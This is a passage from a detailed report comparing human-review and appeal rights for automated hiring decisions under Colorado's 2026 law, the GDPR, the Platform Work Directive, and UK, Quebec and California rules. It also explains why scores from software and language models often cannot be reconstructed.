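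Suppose an employer rejects 10,000 applicants in a year and 5 percent of them appeal. If each review takes twenty minutes, the 500 reviews take about 167 hours, or a little over four weeks of one person's full-time work. If all 10,000 appeal, the reviews take about 3,333 hours, or 83 weeks.

| Share who appeal | Reviews | Hours at 20 minutes each | Cost at $50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 500 | 167 | about $8,300 |
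| 20 percent | 2,000 | 667 | about $33,300 |
| 100 percent | 10,000 | 3,333 | about $166,700 |

The first row comes to 83 cents per rejected applicant, though the hourly rate is an assumption and the table leaves out training, record-keeping and the extra interviews that successful appeals produce. An employer that can afford software to screen 10,000 people would struggle to argue that this cost is commercially unreasonable.

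Because of the 45-day deadline, the number of reviewers an employer needs depends on when appeals arrive as well as how many there are. One person working 40 hours a week has about 257 hours in 45 days, enough for 771 reviews. One reviewer could therefore handle the 500 appeals even if they all arrived on the same day, but the employer would need about thirteen if all 10,000 did.

These figures depend mostly on two guesses, the share of applicants who appeal and the twenty minutes allowed for each review. The share could rise if AI assistants made appealing as easy as clicking a button. Twenty minutes may be too short. At an hour each, 500 reviews would take 500 hours, and the employer would need two full-time reviewers if the appeals all arrived together.

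An employer that did receive 10,000 appeals would have a reasonable claim to do less than a full review of each. The words "to the extent" would then matter, because the employer could still do some review without spending the full 3,333 hours. For example, a person could spend three minutes on each appeal, or 500 hours in total, checking whether the applicant had identified a specific mistake or offered new evidence. If 1,000 applicants had done so, full reviews of their appeals would take another 333 hours. Four reviewers could finish both stages within 45 days. The other 9,000 applicants would get only the three-minute review, which might not be meaningful under the statutory definition, but they would be better off than if the employer refused to review any appeals.

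### The dispute over the rules

Business groups' most persistent complaint was about time. At the October hearing, technology companies, banks and others asked the Attorney General for longer to comply (Law360, *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*). AFSA asked for nine to twelve months, arguing that a company can't build a human review function in weeks. SIFMA wanted enforcement to begin on 1 January 2028. Crenshaw suggested that the Department could stage the duties if it would not delay them all.

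They had some reason to complain. The Colorado Attorney General promised a revised draft by 23 September on the *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page, but the Department's revision was dated 6 October. When Weiser adopted the rules, employers had 43 days before the law took effect. But the duty to offer meaningful human review and the definition of that review had been public since May, so an employer could have chosen and trained reviewers over the summer and adjusted the details later.

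The Chamber found that a cost analysis was missing, but according to the Attorney General's page, anyone could request one within five days of the proposed rules' publication. Although that is a short time to notice and respond to a complex draft, a business federation that had been following the rulemaking since July could probably have met the deadline.

The strongest objection was to the presumption of material influence. Before the August draft, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) had proposed exempting a tool whenever a person with real power to override it exercised independent judgment, even if that person usually agreed with it. The October draft instead presumed influence when the decision-maker had reviewed an output and the decision was consistent with it. Crenshaw replied that this confused correlation with causation and would penalise accuracy, because a recruiter and a tool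 may independently reach the same correct conclusion.

Crenshaw is right that agreement doesn't prove influence. But a presumption only determines who has to produce the evidence, and the employer has that evidence. An employer that fails to rebut the presumption only has to give the applicant a notice and, if reasonable, a review. The résumé-screening experiment suggests that people who see a recommendation often follow it, so the presumption will probably be correct more often than not. The legislature also expressly allowed the Attorney General to use "presumptions, illustrative examples, and objective indicators" to clarify the term.

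CCIA, the technology trade association, wanted a higher threshold. It compared Colorado's "non-de minimis factor" with California's rules, which cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. It also asked for a presumption that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the law where a human keeps full authority. However, the legislature chose the words "non-de minimis", so the Attorney General can explain what they mean but could hardly replace them with California's test.

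SIFMA asked the Department to recognise that software which sorts out cases for human review does not materially influence a decision. Such an exemption would be mostly harmless for people whose cases go to a human, but in hiring, the same sorting that sends 40 applications to a recruiter also rejects 360. The exemption would have to exclude applicants whom no human reviews. Otherwise, it would remove Dana's rights because the software sent someone else's application to a recruiter.

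EPIC (2026), a privacy research centre in Washington, welcomed the rulemaking in July in joint comments with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay. The three groups filed further comments in October urging stronger rules, and the EPIC lawyer Kara Williams testified at the hearing. Thornhill's comment, published by Contestability, gives a reason to want more than the statute provides. A person must be able to identify the grounds of a decision before they can usefully object to it. If Dana knows only that the tool used "employment history", she can ask for a review but won't know to tell the reviewer that two jobs are missing.

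Judging by the parts that Staney reports, neither employers nor consumers got everything they wanted. Employers can keep a tool outside the law's scope by documenting real human judgment, and consumers got firm deadlines and reviews without automated help. Staney quotes the law firm Fisher Phillips as warning employers that saying a human made the final decision is not, by itself, a rebuttal.

### Enforcement and the xAI lawsuit

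Only the Attorney General can enforce these duties. If Dana's employer ignores her request, she can complain to the Attorney General's office, but the law gives her no new right to sue. She keeps her existing rights, so if she believes the tool rejected her because of her race or sex, she can still bring a claim under Colorado's anti-discrimination law. The employer cannot defend itself by showing that it offered her a review. A court would divide fault between the employer and the developer according to each one's share of responsibility.

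If the Attorney General thinks an employer can still cure a violation, the office must send the employer a notice and allow sixty days for the cure before taking action. For a refused review, the obvious cure is to hold the review. The Attorney General does not have to offer a cure period for knowing or repeated violations, so an employer cannot count on being able to refuse every appeal and wait for a notice. The cure provision expires on 1 January 2030.

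The Attorney General must report to the legislature each January, starting in 2028, on the number of enforcement actions and cure periods. That duty expires with the cure period, so there may be only two reports. Neither has to include how many people asked for human review or how often reviewers changed a decision, so the law alone will not produce the missing evidence about appeals.

Enforcement may also be light at first. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the 2026-27 budget year, on the assumption that it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. The law is in force for only half of that year, and the Department has other consumer protection staff, but an office that expected to investigate thousands of refused appeals would need a larger budget. The letter accompanying the October draft included a promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while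 businesses adjusted. Crenshaw complained, correctly, that such a promise isn't binding. Still, it should worry Dana more than her employer, because one ignored appeal over a missed interview is unlikely to count as egregious.

The Attorney General cannot enforce the law for now. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued over the 2024 Act in April 2026. Staney reports that a court order in the case suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. Although the 2024 Act has been repealed, both Mills and Staney describe the suspension as applying to the 2026 law that replaced it. The suspension was still in place on 3 December.

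The suspension does not change the law's effective date. An employer that rejects Dana on 4 January 2027 owes her a notice and, to the extent commercially reasonable, a review, even if nobody can enforce those duties yet. The terms of the order and the judge's ruling will determine whether the Attorney General could later act on violations from this period. Either way, the employer must keep its records of her rejection until January 2030.

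## Human review duties in Europe, the United Kingdom, Quebec and California

Unlike Colorado's law, the general rules on automated decisions in the EU, the UK, Quebec and California do not limit human review to what is feasible or commercially reasonable. They narrow the duty mainly by applying it only to decisions that software makes more or less alone. A French employer that wants to avoid reviewing a rejection therefore has a much stronger argument if it claims that a person made the decision than if it claims that the applicant's data are lost.

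### The GDPR's right to human intervention

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, an employer may not make a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An employer that relies on contract or consent must give the person at least the right to "obtain human intervention", to express a point of view and to contest the decision.

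If Dana had applied in the EU, her employer would probably have relied on the contract exception, since an applicant who wants a job is hardly free to refuse consent. That exception requires the automated decision to be necessary. In guidelines revised in 2018, European data protection regulators accepted that it may be necessary when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications and has no other practical way to sift them. European law therefore uses something like a feasibility test to decide whether an employer may automate at all. An employer that passes this test still owes human intervention to every rejected applicant who asks for it. Dana's employer might not pass, because spending twenty minutes on each of the 400 applications would take 133 hours, which is a lot of work but clearly possible.

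The employer's grounds for refusing a request are narrow. Article 12 lets it refuse requests that are "manifestly unfounded or excessive" if it can prove that they are. An applicant who asks once about one rejection is not making an excessive request, even if 10,000 others are doing the same. The same article gives the employer a month to respond, which it can extend by two more for complex or numerous requests.

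Article 22 doesn't specify what the person who intervenes must do. The reviewer probably has to do more than repeat the software's calculation, because otherwise the right to express a point of view would have little effect. It is less clear whether the reviewer must make a fresh decision.

### When a score counts as a decision

The Court of Justice of the EU's *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023) brought under the rule many cases in which one company calculates a score and a person at another company makes the final decision. The word "solely" had seemed to exclude such cases. A lender had refused a woman a loan because of negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, and she asked the agency for the data it held about her. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers made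 the actual decisions.

The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the agency's customer, such as a bank, "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court was concerned that a narrower reading would leave people unable to get an explanation from anyone. The agency wouldn't owe one because it had made no decision, and the bank generally wouldn't have the information to give one.

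Dana has the same problem, because her employer sees only her total and rank. The Court worded its answer for credit agencies, but its reasoning probably applies to hiring too, because it does not depend on anything specific to lending. If so, the calculation of Dana's score of 71 was an automated decision, even if a recruiter approved the list of forty interviewees.

The Court did not say exactly how strongly a recruiter must rely on the score for the rule to apply. Following the score in almost all cases is enough, while a recruiter who departs from the ranking a third of the time is probably outside the rule. This trigger is still narrower than the one in Colorado's 2026 law.

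The ruling also raises the question of which company owes Dana the review. SCHUFA was a "controller", meaning it decided for itself why and how to process people's data. A hiring tool's developer often processes data only on the employer's instructions. The employer is then responsible for both the scoring and the rejection, so Dana has only one company to deal with. A developer that keeps applicants' results and reuses them for other employers, as pymetrics did, looks more like SCHUFA and might have its own duties to her.

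### What the employer has to explain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court of Justice explained how much people are entitled to know about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The information she received, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good.

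An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought the woman being scored needed the personal data behind her score, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert would also have given her a list of scores the company had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

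The Court of Justice, by contrast, recognised a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied", in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step satisfies this requirement, but the company must still explain its decision even when the calculation is complex.

The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Dana's employer might write that she would have tied with the last person invited to interview if her experience value had been 70 instead of 60. This would be more useful to her than a table of weights, because she would know to look at her employment history. An employer that kept none of her values couldn't tell her this. The judgment doesn't settle what happens then, because it concerns calculations that are hard to explain rather than data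 that no longer exist. According to the Court's press release, however, an Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet should at least have given adequate reasons for being unable to provide the information.

A company also cannot refuse to explain a decision just because it thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret. It must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court ruled that the GDPR does not allow a blanket exclusion like the one in Austrian law, which generally denied people access to their data where this would compromise a trade secret. An employer therefore cannot withhold all the information from Dana because its developer calls the model confidential, although she may not get to see all of it.

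Italian courts reached a similar position on explanations in a public employment case. The legal scholar Biber describes how software used by the education ministry to place teachers assigned thousands of them to the wrong posts. In April 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, required an explanation of the software's "technical formula" that judges and citizens could understand, but did not require the ministry to publish the code. That September a court in Lazio went further and held that software may only assist human judgment in administrative decisions. Both rulings rest on principles of public administration, so they do not bind private employers.

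### The Uber dismissals

The best European evidence on what counts as human involvement comes from the case of four Uber drivers who lost their accounts over alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber's software used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud, and two members of a risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required these employees to analyse other facts as well as the software's findings. The drivers received messages telling them that the decision was final.

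The Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's process as meaningful human intervention, according to the law firm De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. The court relied on Uber's account that a specialist team investigated each fraud signal and that two employees had to agree. As Uber described it, this process is more careful than the one most rejected job applicants get.

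On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, finding that the decisions about three of the drivers were solely automated and that Uber had broken Article 22. Fountain Court (2023), a London barristers' chambers with a member who advised the drivers' lawyer, quotes the court as calling the reviews little more than "a purely symbolic act". Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these three drivers or let them give their side.

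Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before deactivating the account, and the court considered this enough to make real human involvement plausible. That driver lost the Article 22 claim and the related claim for information.

The number of reviewers and the existence of a protocol do little to prove human involvement if the employer can't show what the reviewers did. Speaking to the person is good evidence that someone considered the case. Awkwardly, this means the driver whom Uber treated more fairly at the start, by interviewing them, had weaker rights afterwards. That is reasonable if the interview was a genuine chance to answer the accusation, which is most of what a later review would offer, but it would be bad if employers began holding brief interviews only to escape Article 22.

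The court also required an explanation. The commentary *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time") (Metikoš, 2023) describes the required content as the factors behind a decision and their weights "at an aggregated level", with enough detail for the person to understand the reasons. For Dana, this would mean learning that predicted tenure made up a tenth of her score. Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, objected that such information could expose trade secrets, but the court held that this risk could not justify withholding everything.

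Metikoš regrets that the court limited the explanation to fully automated decisions. Applicants have just as much reason to want an explanation when a recruiter rejects them with substantial help from software, and the Austrian data protection authority had granted one in such a case in 2020. The limitation matters less since the Court of Justice decided SCHUFA, eight months after the court's ruling, because more scores now count as automated decisions in themselves.

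The drivers did not get their explanations immediately after winning. In October 2023, the District Court found that Uber had not obeyed the order in two drivers' cases, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, published by ADCU, the drivers' union that supported the litigation. The court could impose penalties because people can take GDPR claims to court themselves, whereas a Colorado applicant must rely on the Attorney General to act.

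A later claim would extend Article 22 beyond dismissals. In *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, published by the Dutch judiciary (Rechtspraak), a foundation argues on drivers' behalf that Uber also breaks the prohibition by using software to set their pay for each ride and choose who is offered it. If the claim succeeds, drivers could gain a right to human intervention in thousands of small decisions a day, and the cost of review would become a much more serious objection than it is for job rejections.

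### Whether the Digital Omnibus has changed Article 22

Article 22 is unchanged so far. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package intended to simplify EU digital law. The proposal would have replaced the prohibition with a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed. It would also have stated that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. An employer with 400 applications could then have rejected 360 people automatically without showing that reading them all was impractical. The proposal would have kept the right to human intervention.

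EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, criticised the move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In February 2026 the member states discussed the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a draft that appeared to drop the change. EDRi welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed their final negotiating position on 21 October, the date of the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* does not list a change to Article 22 among the main changes, though a news summary could easily have left one out. Talks with the European Parliament can begin only after Parliament settles its own position, so employers should plan on the current text for now.

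The other half of the package is already law. It postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including hiring tools, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026). Those duties include human oversight. Biber, writing about the draft Act, notes that the overseer could disregard or reverse the tool's output but would probably notice only obvious failures. This oversight doesn't depend on an applicant's request, and it wouldn't give Dana an appeal.

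### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, has the most detailed European rules on reviewing automated decisions about workers. It covers companies such as Uber that organise work through an app, whether the people doing the work are employees or self-employed. Under Article 11, a worker can ask for an explanation and a review of any decision that an automated system took or supported.

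The platform must provide a contact person with the competence, training and authority to discuss the facts and reasons behind the decision. If it suspends or closes an account or refuses payment, it must also give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. When a worker requests a review, the platform has two weeks to send a precise, properly substantiated written reply, so a one-line message that the decision stands would not qualify.

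If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must rectify it within two weeks. If that isn't possible, the platform must offer adequate compensation. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, which may mean changing the software or no longer using it.

Suppose Dana delivers food for a platform whose software wrongly flags her for fraud. The platform suspends her account for ten days, during which she would have earned €600. It can restore the account but not the ten days, so it should pay her for the lost earnings. By contrast, under the feasibility clause in Colorado's 2024 Act, if a required step was impossible, the employer would not have owed her that step or anything in its place.

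The same rule would be useful in hiring, where the job is often filled before anyone finds the error. The compensation would usually be small. If a job was worth $40,000 more to Dana than her alternatives, and each of forty interviewees had an equal chance of getting it, losing the interview cost her about $1,000. Even that amount would give an employer some reason to correct the error before the interviews ended. But the directive gives review rights to people who perform platform work, which probably excludes applicants whom a platform rejects.

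Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close an account, so a platform can't fire a driver automatically and rely on a later review to fix mistakes. It also protects staff who oversee automated systems from dismissal or discipline for doing that job, including when they override the software. The HR and banking professionals in the European Commission's experiment were unwilling to challenge their employers' guidelines, which suggests that reviewers are unlikely to use their formal authority to override software without some protection of this kind.

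Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. A worker generally cannot rely on a directive directly against a private company, so the deadline did not by itself give every driver an enforceable right. A driver whose country is late can ask a court to read existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, and can still rely on the GDPR. The Commission can sue late governments, but this can take years. Drivers and platforms therefore have to check the national statute before relying on the two-week deadlines. It may also give workers more than the directive requires.

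### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed its rules on automated decisions. The Act replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 2026. A solely automated decision no longer needs to fall under one of Article 22's three exceptions, unless it relies on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The employer must still have a lawful basis for processing the applicant's data.

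In return, the employer owes safeguards for every significant decision it makes without meaningful human involvement. It must give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. None of these duties depends on feasibility or cost. Dana's British employer could therefore automate more easily than a French one, but it would have no more freedom to refuse her a review.

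The right is now limited mainly by whether a human was meaningfully involved in the decision. The Act requires anyone assessing that involvement to consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, which includes scoring people on their likely performance or behaviour. Merely approving the software's result does not count as meaningful involvement under the ICO's test.

Applicants for the same job can have different rights. In the ICO's case study of the red, amber and green dashboard, a candidate marked red can demand human intervention, but an amber candidate cannot if the manager rejected her after reading her answers properly, even though the software may have influenced that decision too. An employer that doesn't record which files the manager opened will struggle to tell which candidates have this right. Offering a review to both groups would be simpler and safer.

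Someone rejected by a fixed "kill question" probably has no right to human review, because the ICO doesn't treat that outcome as a decision in the legal sense. This seems harmless if the applicant correctly answered a question about whether she may legally work in the country, but less so if she clicked the wrong box, since no one has to look at the mistake.

British applicants can complain to the ICO or go to court for an order and compensation. Few people would sue over a missed interview, but an employer that never answers requests would still run a risk that it doesn't face under Colorado's 2026 law.

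### Quebec's right to submit observations

Since September 2023, section 12.1 of Quebec's private-sector privacy law has covered any decision "based exclusively on automated processing" of personal information. "Exclusively" is at least as strict as the GDPR's "solely", and Quebec's legislature has not added anything like SCHUFA's rule about scores. But the decision does not have to be significant, so an applicant need not show that losing an interview was serious enough.

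The employer must tell Dana that the decision was automated no later than when it tells her the result. If she asks, it must also tell her which personal information it used, the reasons and "the principal factors and parameters" behind the decision, and that she has the right to have the information corrected. This is more specific than Colorado's 2026 statute, which requires the employer to disclose only the categories and sources of her data. Dana could ask for the employment dates the software extracted from her CV and see that two jobs were missing.

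The employer must then give Dana an opportunity to submit observations to a member of staff "in a position to review the decision". Read literally, the section entitles her to be heard by someone who could change the decision, but it doesn't expressly require that person to reconsider it or reply. The better reading is that the person must at least consider her observations, since there would be little sense in sending them to someone free to ignore them. Even so, the right is vaguer than the GDPR's right to contest a decision.

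Quebec has no exception for infeasible or expensive reviews. An employer can listen to an applicant whatever happened to her data, which may be one advantage of defining the duty so modestly. An employer that lost her four values would have trouble meeting the duty to disclose the information it used, but it could still receive her CV and her account of the missing jobs.

Quebec's privacy regulator can impose a penalty of up to C$10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, on a company that fails to inform people about automated decisions or to let them submit observations. If a company breaches the law intentionally or through gross negligence and the breach injures someone, a court must also award at least C$1,000 in punitive damages.

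### California: an appeal or an opt-out

From 1 January 2027, the day Colorado's new law takes effect, California's privacy regulations will give people a right to opt out of automated decision-making technology for significant decisions, including hiring. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that a business can avoid offering the opt-out by providing an appeal to a human reviewer. An employer that can't provide human review can therefore comply by offering the opt-out, but technical difficulty doesn't excuse it from doing one or the other.

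Dana would have to opt out before knowing her score, but she could appeal after seeing it. Most employers will probably prefer appeals. If 40 of her employer's 400 applicants opted out, a recruiter spending twenty minutes on each application would need over 13 hours, and some way to compare those applicants with the 360 who had scores. Ten appeals would take a little over three hours at the same rate.

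The reviewer on appeal must have authority to overturn the decision. The regulations' definition of human involvement in the original decision describes more fully what a competent person does. According to Zweifel-Keegan, that person must know how to interpret and use the tool's output, analyse it with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision on that basis. An appeal reviewer who could not meet this standard would be a poor substitute for a person deciding properly the first time.

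That standard assumes that the human looks at the score, but it allows the reviewer to make a preliminary decision first, as Green suggests. Dana's reviewer could record that decision before seeing the score of 71, then analyse the output and explain any difference.

Many applicants will have neither option. The regulations apply only to businesses that pass one of three thresholds: roughly $28 million in annual revenue, personal information on at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing personal information. They also cover only tools that a business uses to make a decision without human involvement. If a recruiter meets the three-part standard, the rules don't apply to the decision, much as in the UK.

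In hiring, a business is also exempt from offering an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the tool solely to assess an applicant's ability to perform, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. Under this exception, Dana's employer could use the skills and test components of her score, and probably experience. But predicted tenure estimates how long she would stay, and someone can be excellent at a job and leave after a year. On an ordinary reading, a tool that includes that prediction is not used *solely* to assess ability to perform, so the employer would have to remove the prediction or offer Dana an opt-out or an appeal.

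The exception also gives employers a reason to test their tools, because they need some basis for claiming that a tool works. This responds to Green's complaint that lawmakers use human review to excuse software nobody has justified. But a tool can work well on average and still misread Dana's CV, and she would then have no appeal under these regulations. She could use her general right to correct personal information to add the missing jobs, but nobody would have to reconsider the rejection.

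If the employer does use a covered tool, Dana has a right to learn, according to Zweifel-Keegan, the tool's specific purpose, how it processed her information, including its parameters and her own output, and how the business used that output. She would see her 71 and should learn something about how the tool produced it. However, California places no documentation duties on developers, so her employer would have to secure this information from them by contract.

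California's legislature tried to give workers stronger protections with Senate Bill 7, the No Robo Bosses Act. As introduced, the bill would have let workers appeal automated employment decisions to a human reviewer. The version that passed in September 2025 focused on discipline, dismissal and account deactivation. It would have barred employers from relying solely on software for these decisions and, when they relied mainly on software, required a human reviewer to gather other relevant information. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, saying it was too broad and that the state should first see how well the new privacy regulations worked.

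Assembly Bill 1018 covered housing, credit and other important decisions as well as employment. It would have let people correct the data behind an automated decision and appeal the outcome. The Assembly passed it in June 2025, but it stalled in the Senate in September and carried over into the 2026 session. Employers preparing for January 2027 should check whether that session added duties beyond those in the privacy regulations.

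### Where each law puts its limit

The entries for Colorado cover both the 2024 clause, which never took effect, and the law that replaced it.

| Law | Trigger | Reviewer | Limit | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | A solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect, including some scores | A person acting for the employer | No feasibility or cost limit; the employer may refuse unfounded or excessive requests | Human intervention and a right to contest; a complaint or court claim |
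| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | A decision about a platform worker that software took or supported | The platform, with a trained contact person to explain the decision | Platform work only; enforcement depends on national law | Written reply within two weeks; rectification, or compensation if that is impossible |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | A person acting for the employer | No feasibility or cost limit | Human intervention and a right to contest; a complaint or court claim |
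| Quebec, section 12.1 | An exclusively automated decision | A staff member in a position to review the decision | No feasibility or cost limit | A chance to submit observations; penalties and possible damages |
| California privacy regulations, from 1 January 2027 | A significant decision by a covered business without human involvement | A person with authority to overturn the decision | The employer may offer an opt-out instead; some hiring tools are exempt | Possible reversal on appeal; enforcement by the state |
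| Colorado's 2024 Act, never in force | An adverse decision in which the tool was a substantial factor | A human, with no stated qualifications | Human review only "if technically feasible" | An appeal with no specified outcome; enforcement by the Attorney General |
| Colorado's 2026 law, from 1 January 2027 | An adverse decision that the tool materially influenced | A trained person with authority to change the decision | Review only "to the extent commercially reasonable" | Review and reconsideration; enforcement by the Attorney General |

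## Why a score sometimes cannot be reconstructed

A British or Quebec employer owes Dana a review even if it has lost her data. But a reviewer who does not make a fresh decision will need to know how the software arrived at her score of 71. This requires the input values, the tool's version and settings, the context in which it ran (such as the other applicants in a ranking), and an account of how the inputs produced the output. An employer can lose any one of these and still have the rest.

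| What is missing | How it gets lost | What the reviewer can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Input values | Someone overwrites, refreshes or deletes the data | Check the facts the tool used |
| Tool version and settings | The developer updates or retires the model, or nobody records the weights, prompt or cutoff | Repeat the calculation |
| Context | Nobody keeps the other applicants' scores or the order in which the tool compared them | Verify a rank or a cutoff |
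| Account of the calculation | The developer keeps it secret, or the model is too complex for anyone to give one | Say which input made the difference |

### How inputs disappear

Many databases hold only the current value of each field. If the software scores Dana in January and she adds a job to her profile in March, she unintentionally overwrites the employment history the software used.

Other inputs are never saved. A parser might extract dates from Dana's CV, pass an experience value of 60 to the scoring model and save neither. The employer still has her CV and can run the parser again. But if the developer has since fixed the parser, it will find all her jobs, and the reviewer may never learn that the old version missed two.

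Data from outside the company are harder to recover because the employer never controlled them. Predicted tenure might rely on a data company's monthly estimates of how long people in similar jobs stay, and an employer that asks for Dana's value in April will get April's figure. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from one run to the next, lists live databases and web pages among the causes. Repeating such a run, including one by a hiring agent that looks applicants up online, requires a saved copy of what the tool received the first time.

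Employers have good reasons to delete video and audio recordings, which are bulky and sensitive, but they may keep the measurements the software took from them, such as how fast the applicant spoke. A reviewer can recalculate a score from those measurements but can't check them without the recording. For example, the reviewer couldn't tell if the software had treated a bad internet connection as hesitation.

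### Updated and retired tools

The tool that scored Dana consisted of a parser, a model, four weights and a cutoff, and somebody could have changed any of these since. Settings are easy to lose because they often seem too trivial to write down, like the search keywords that nobody at Barcelona Activa recorded.

The exact version of a hosted language model can be hard to find out. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) tested several models for bias on invented job applicants, borrowers and patients. In their August 2026 runs, their client software let them choose a tier of model but did not report which version responded. They could not name the version even though they planned to publish their data, so an HR department that has never thought about versions is unlikely to know which one it used.

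Running Dana's application through the successor model isn't a reliable way to reconstruct the original score. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) had three language models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, judge the same résumés. The models' final judgments differed on 39 percent of them, and GPT-5.1 gave higher scores on average than the other two.

The same score can also mean different things from different models. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) had four models score synthetic résumés out of 100 and decide whether to shortlist them. For each model, they found the cutoff score that best matched its shortlisting decisions. The cutoffs were 53, 56, 73 and 73, so a score of 71 would roughly mean "shortlist" from two models and "reject" from the other two. An employer that switched models but kept its old cutoff could change its hiring standard without noticing.

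### Scores that depend on other applicants

To verify Dana's cutoff, which came from the ranking, a reviewer needs the scores of all 400 applicants, though not their names.

Some tools compare applicants directly, and their results can depend on the order in which the résumés appear. When Roy and colleagues showed the models two résumés at a time, all four chose the stronger one more often if it came second. Two of them chose it less than half the time if it came first. In lists of four, the strongest résumé did best when it came last. To repeat such a comparison, a reviewer would therefore need to know which résumés the model saw together and in what order. Scoring each résumé separately, as *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) does, avoids this problem. Only the rank and any rank-based cutoff then depend on the rest of the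 pool.

A dispute over dependent scores arose in Houston, where the school district used a measure of students' progress called EVAAS to evaluate teachers and sometimes dismiss them. *Audrey Amrein Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM* (Ravitch, 2017) reproduces part of a federal court's ruling on it. Although the data still existed, the district had told teachers that it couldn't recalculate one person's score alone. It would have had to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might have changed every other teacher's score.

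### Secret calculations and complex ones

The Houston teachers also received no explanation of how their scores were calculated. According to a case summary by Midpage, a legal research site, the software company SAS treated its source code, equations and underlying data as trade secrets. The district did not audit the scores and conceded that teachers could not replicate them. The teachers' union AFT quotes the court as finding that the teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores.

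SAS could presumably have reconstructed the scores by repeating the calculations, but the people with most reason to look for mistakes could not. Complexity causes a different problem, because the developer of a large model may be able to repeat a calculation exactly and still be unable to explain why the result was 71 and not 75.

Secrecy is often a bigger obstacle to an appeal than complexity. A reviewer with access to a model can correct an input and re-run it, even if nobody understands how the model works. The reviewer can't do this if the developer withholds the formula, however simple it is.

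### Language models that change their answers

An employer that scores CVs with a language model can keep the CV, the instructions and the exact model version and still get a different score when it runs the model again. This has two main causes.

One reason is deliberate randomness. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the surrounding software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, while at higher settings it picks less probable ones more often. If "71" has a probability of 40 percent and "74" has 30 percent, whether Dana gets an interview depends partly on chance.

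Hydari and Iqbal point out that this randomness is repeatable in principle, because a formula generates the random numbers from a starting state. Someone who fixed that state, the model, the prompt and the numerical environment would get the same text again, but customers of a hosted model seldom control all of these.

The other cause is rounding, which affects the result even at a temperature of zero. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

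Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, attributes the varying order mainly to batching, in which a server handles many customers' requests together. How the server divides up its sums depends on the number of requests, so Dana's score can depend on how busy the server was when the employer submitted her CV. The unpredictable timing of parallel processors is often blamed, but it isn't the main cause, because repeating the same multiplication on the same data gives identical results. The differences caused by batching are tiny, but they can reverse the choice between two almost equally probable tokens, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that choice. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the number and version of the graphics processors can also change the answer.

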